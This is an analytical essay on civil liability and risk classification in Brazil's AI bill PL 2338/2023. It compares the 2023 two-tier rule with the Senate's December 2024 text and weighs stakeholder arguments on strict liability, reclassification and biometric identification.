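*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) would require a developer or deployer whose AI system causes damage to repair all of it, however autonomous the system is (article 27). The rule does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, because the bill does not count them as deployers.

The victim's burden of proof depends on the system's risk class. Liability is strict for high-risk systems and for excessive-risk systems, which the bill bans. For all other systems, the bill presumes fault and the defendant has to prove due care. The high-risk list in article 17 includes recruitment, credit rating, medical diagnosis, biometric identification and self-driving cars that could injure people. A job applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software would therefore have to prove the loss and its cause, but not that anyone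 was careless.

Under article 28, defendants escape liability by proving that they did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it. They also escape if the victim or a third party was solely to blame, or if the cause was an unforeseeable external event. Brazilian courts use "external" for events outside the risks of the defendant's own business, so a software bug would probably not qualify. The article has no defence for risks that nobody could have known, a defence Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues had raised as a possibility in 2022.

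It also leaves out the Consumer Code's defence that the product had no defect. The victim of a high-risk system could therefore win even if the system worked exactly as designed, which is the case that worried Ferreira. The victim must still have suffered damage in the legal sense, which a bank does not cause by correctly refusing a loan to someone who cannot repay it.

Article 27 makes the developer and deployer of a high-risk system liable "to the extent of their participation in the damage", a phrase that could cause trouble for victims. The employer could argue that the job applicant may claim only part of her loss from it and must pursue the software company for the rest. The applicant would reply that article 942 of the Civil Code lets her collect the whole sum from either company, and that the phrase only governs how they later divide the compensation between themselves. This dispute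 matters most if the software company is abroad or bankrupt.

Article 29 keeps consumer cases under the Consumer Code, while the bill's other rules still apply. That would make it hard for a company to argue that the AI law had displaced the Code, a problem the 2022 proposal had left unresolved. The risk class therefore matters mainly outside consumer relations, for example to job applicants, employees and businesses.

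### The Senate returns to the codes

The Senate committee dropped the two-tier rule. Its rapporteur, Gomes (2024), explained in *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* that his June text applied the general rules of the Civil Code and the Consumer Code. He argued that much AI is already part of everyday life and that experience has shown these statutes to be adequate. Elsewhere in the report, he lists spelling correction, antivirus software, spam filters and most video games as examples of such AI.

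This argument is good for spam filters but much weaker for software that selects students or decides who receives public benefits. Gomes himself puts such software among the systems that need greater care, and courts have had far less experience with the harm these systems cause.

The text approved in December 2024 keeps his approach. Consumer cases follow the Consumer Code, and other cases follow the Civil Code and any special statutes. When judges decide which regime applies, they must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk, and whether the law already sets a specific liability regime for the defendant. They must also reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove the claim, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome. The Code of Civil Procedure (article 373) already allows judges to shift the burden when proof is excessively difficult,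 so the bill's main change is to make the shift mandatory.

Under this text, the job applicant would no longer be guaranteed strict liability. She could still argue that using recruitment software is a risky activity under article 927 of the Civil Code, and the system's high-risk classification would help her. If the judge disagreed, the companies would probably have to disprove fault, because she cannot examine the software. A developer with good test records might then win, whereas under the 2023 bill it would have to pay no matter how careful it had been.

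Four senators voted against the text on 10 December 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. The bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber amends it, which helps to explain why the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted an agreement before a vote. In June 2026 he ruled out an immediate vote, and Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) reported that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections.

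On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill together with 37 attached proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). So the December 2024 text is the latest version that either house is known to have approved, and the Chamber could still change the liability chapter.

### The difficulty of classifying a system

At the hearing of 1 July 2024, Peck Pinheiro spoke about risk classification in Gomes's June text. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she did not mention the liability chapter. She began with article 12, which requires developers and deployers to assess a system's risk before they sell or use it. She said the first challenge is to put the system in the right class.

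Gomes's text shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system is high-risk. In his report, he rejects a proposal to remove credit assessment from the high-risk list, saying its consequences for people are undeniable. But the list in the same document has no entry for credit assessment, although the 2023 list had one. A lender would have to work out whether its system is still high-risk because a loan counts as an essential private service, which is on the list.

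Developers and deployers may also disagree about whether a system is high risk. For example, a developer could reasonably classify a document summariser as low risk, and an employer could then use it to screen job applications. Article 16 would reduce this uncertainty by letting sector authorities publish lists of what is and is not high risk, much as Peck Pinheiro had proposed in 2022. Developers and deployers could also petition the authorities if they thought their system was not high risk.

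Peck Pinheiro also objected to reclassification. Under article 12, the authority may move a system to another class after notifying the company and hearing its defence. She acknowledged these safeguards but said AI investments are expensive and take years to pay off. A company whose system became high risk would have to appoint a governance officer, keep automatic logs, carry out further tests and assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The authority might even move the system into the prohibited class.

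Her concern about cost is reasonable, but the authority needs some power to reclassify systems, since companies assess their own and have an incentive to choose a low risk class. A transition period would address the cost better than making classifications permanent. The June text already gives public bodies a reasonable time to adapt high-risk systems already in use when the law takes effect (article 22), and Congress could do the same for companies after a reclassification.

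The risk of a new ban was greater under the 2023 bill, which let the authority add uses to the prohibited list (article 18). The corresponding article in the June text mentions only the high-risk list, so a company's main risk under that text would be a finding that an existing ban already covered its system.

Peck Pinheiro also criticised open-ended wording in article 13, such as the reference to conduct that causes or is likely to cause harm to safety or other fundamental rights. In the article, this phrase applies only to systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, although on its own it could cover almost anything. The phrase is also narrower than the 2023 wording, which covered behaviour "against the foundations of this Law".

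### Cameras in schools, shops and stadiums

Her most detailed criticism was of the ban on real-time remote biometric identification in spaces open to the public. The exceptions cover criminal investigations, missing persons and serious threats to life, offenders caught in the act, and the recapture of fugitives. Peck Pinheiro pointed out that these mostly concern public security, and asked what would happen to private security in schools, shops, shopping centres, bank branches and sports arenas. She was also representing two institutes that work with business sectors, especially education. She said schools had invested heavily in security since the previous year, after attacks.

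The wording of the bill supports her. The 2023 version restricted this technology only in public security work and treated other biometric identification as high risk. The June text extended the ban to everyone but kept exceptions written mainly for the police. A school might rely on the exception for an imminent threat to life during an attack, but it could hardly use that exception to scan every visitor on an ordinary day.

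Her example of drones that guard farms and industrial plants is less convincing. The ban on biometric identification covers only spaces open to the public, which most farms and factories are not, and it does not apply to a drone that detects an intruder without identifying him.

She suggested that Congress either remove named technologies from the law and keep only risk criteria, or add private security, the performance of contracts and the protection of vulnerable people to the exceptions. She preferred to regulate such uses sector by sector. The Brazilian lawyers' institute, IAB, took a similar view of the 4 July version, arguing that the law should regulate uses of the technology through general principles. But general criteria bring back the open wording that Peck Pinheiro also disliked, because somebody still has to decide, for example, whether a shopping centre may scan its customers'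 faces.

Congress could accept her exception for private security and still make companies pay for false matches. If a shopping centre's system mistook a customer for a known thief and the guards detained him, he could probably claim under the Consumer Code without proving fault, whether or not the AI law allowed the camera. She accepted the need for protection against bias and discrimination but did not discuss compensation for such mistakes.

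### What reclassification would do to liability

Under the 2023 bill, reclassification could change the outcome of a lawsuit. For example, software that helps supermarkets detect fraud by their suppliers is not on the high-risk list. Suppose it wrongly flags a small cheese maker, and a supermarket chain cancels its orders. The cheese maker would be claiming as a business, not as a consumer, so its case would probably fall under the bill's own rules.

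If the software is not high risk, the law presumes fault, but the developer can avoid liability by proving that it tested the software properly and corrected known errors. If the authority has reclassified the same software as high risk, the developer has to pay for the same mistake even if it can prove that it took this care.

It could also be unclear whether a reclassification applies to earlier harm. If the authority reclassifies the software in June, the cheese maker may want to rely on that decision for orders it lost in March. Whether it can probably depends on why the classification changed. If the developer had misread the existing list, the software was high risk all along and strict liability should apply. If the authority had added a new use to the list, applying the stricter rule retroactively would be unfair. This is an inference, because the liability chapter has no rule on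 the point.

According to Gomes, the June 2024 text broke the automatic link between risk class and liability regime because it left liability to the general codes. The reclassification that Peck Pinheiro criticised would therefore have raised a company's compliance costs without automatically changing the liability regime. It could still have affected a lawsuit, because a judge might treat the high-risk class as a sign of a risky activity. The December text makes the connection more explicit because judges must consider the degree of risk, but the class alone does not decide the case.

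### Who can prevent the harm, and who can prove it

Supporters of strict liability point out that companies know far more about their systems than victims do, which makes it hard for victims to prove fault. Idec (2024), a consumer protection institute, gave this reason when it asked the Senate in May 2024 to make liability strict and joint for all AI systems. Jurists raised the same concern in the 2021 open letter. Supporters also argue that strict liability helps prevent harm. The developer chooses the training data and the deployer chooses where to use the system, while the victim often has no choice. Companies that must pay for every accident have a reason to look for safer designs, including ones that no court would have thought to require.

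Reversing the burden of proof answers part of this argument, because it makes the company explain what it did. But the company writes most of the records it will use to prove it was careful, and the victim may need an expensive expert to challenge them. Even with perfect records, the victim would still bear the loss from an accident that happened despite the company's care.

The jurists who replied to the open letter in 2022 feared that strict liability would discourage investment. The best argument for this view is that a small company could do everything a court could ask and still face a claim large enough to close it. Rodrigo Scotti, who represented the Brazilian AI association Abria at the July 2024 hearing, said that uncertain rules were already harming investment and that only large companies could afford the bill's governance requirements. He cited a count of at least 69 obligations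 in the Brazilian draft, compared with 39 in the European law. But companies have to pay for compliance even if they never harm anyone, so his objection to these obligations is separate from the objection to strict liability.

The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), called for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights. Many supporters of strict liability could agree with that, since requiring the company to pay regardless of fault is also a clear rule.

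The Consumer Code has imposed strict liability on most suppliers since 1990, so a strict rule for AI would add much less to companies' exposure than one would think from the debate. The added cost would fall mainly on companies whose systems harm businesses, employees and job applicants. Insurance could spread that cost, although a new company with no claims history might have to pay a high premium.

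Costa-Ribeiro, the startup founder who thought the existing codes were enough, complained at the July hearing that a well-funded American competitor could serve Brazilian clients without hiring anyone in Brazil. Strict liability would also apply to that competitor if it caused damage in Brazil, but a victim would find it harder to collect from a company with no office or assets there.

Judges know the existing codes and can adapt them to new products. Outside consumer law, however, the codes are less predictable. Neither a job applicant nor a developer can know before the lawsuit whether the judge will treat recruitment software as a risky activity, and the higher courts may take years to settle the question.

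Peck Pinheiro did not choose between strict and fault-based liability in her July speech. Her concern about the cost of regulation brings her close to Scotti, and her 2022 advice to leave other statutes alone fits Gomes's solution. Neither view commits her to fault-based liability, because the Consumer Code, which she wanted to leave alone, mostly imposes strict liability.

### Is the risk class a sound basis for liability?

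The idea behind the two-tier rule of 2023 is sensible. Strict liability applies where mistakes are likely to be serious, and companies with less dangerous products can defend themselves by showing they took care. A published list of high-risk systems also lets a company buy insurance before it sells a system, without guessing what a judge will later call risky.

But the risk class depends on the type of use, not on the harm a victim suffered. The cheese maker could go bankrupt because of a system outside the high-risk class, while an applicant might lose only one interview because of a high-risk recruitment system. The cheese maker's claim would be harder to win, even though the loss was larger.

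The list is also unstable. In 2023 it included all biometric identification systems. The June 2024 list kept only those that recognise emotions, because Gomes thought biometric identification does not usually have the potential to cause significant damage. Suppose a factory gate fails to recognise an employee's face and she loses a day's pay. If the 2023 rule had been kept with the 2024 list, the company that made the gate could have defended itself by proving due care, even though the gate and her loss would have been the same.

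Senator Pontes wanted a committee to update the risk tables regularly, because a system that is high risk today may be low risk tomorrow. This is a good way to decide which systems need inspection, but it is less reliable for deciding compensation, since each update could change what victims have to prove. Peck Pinheiro's objection to reclassification therefore applies to victims as well as investors, though she raised it only for companies.

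Idec's proposal would avoid this problem by applying strict liability to every class, but it would treat a spelling checker like a self-driving car. The difference in cost may be smaller than it sounds, because a spelling checker rarely injures anyone. The Senate's solution lets the judge weigh the system's degree of risk and its autonomy. This avoids a sudden change of regime when a system moves from one class to another, but companies and victims won't know which regime applies until the judge rules.
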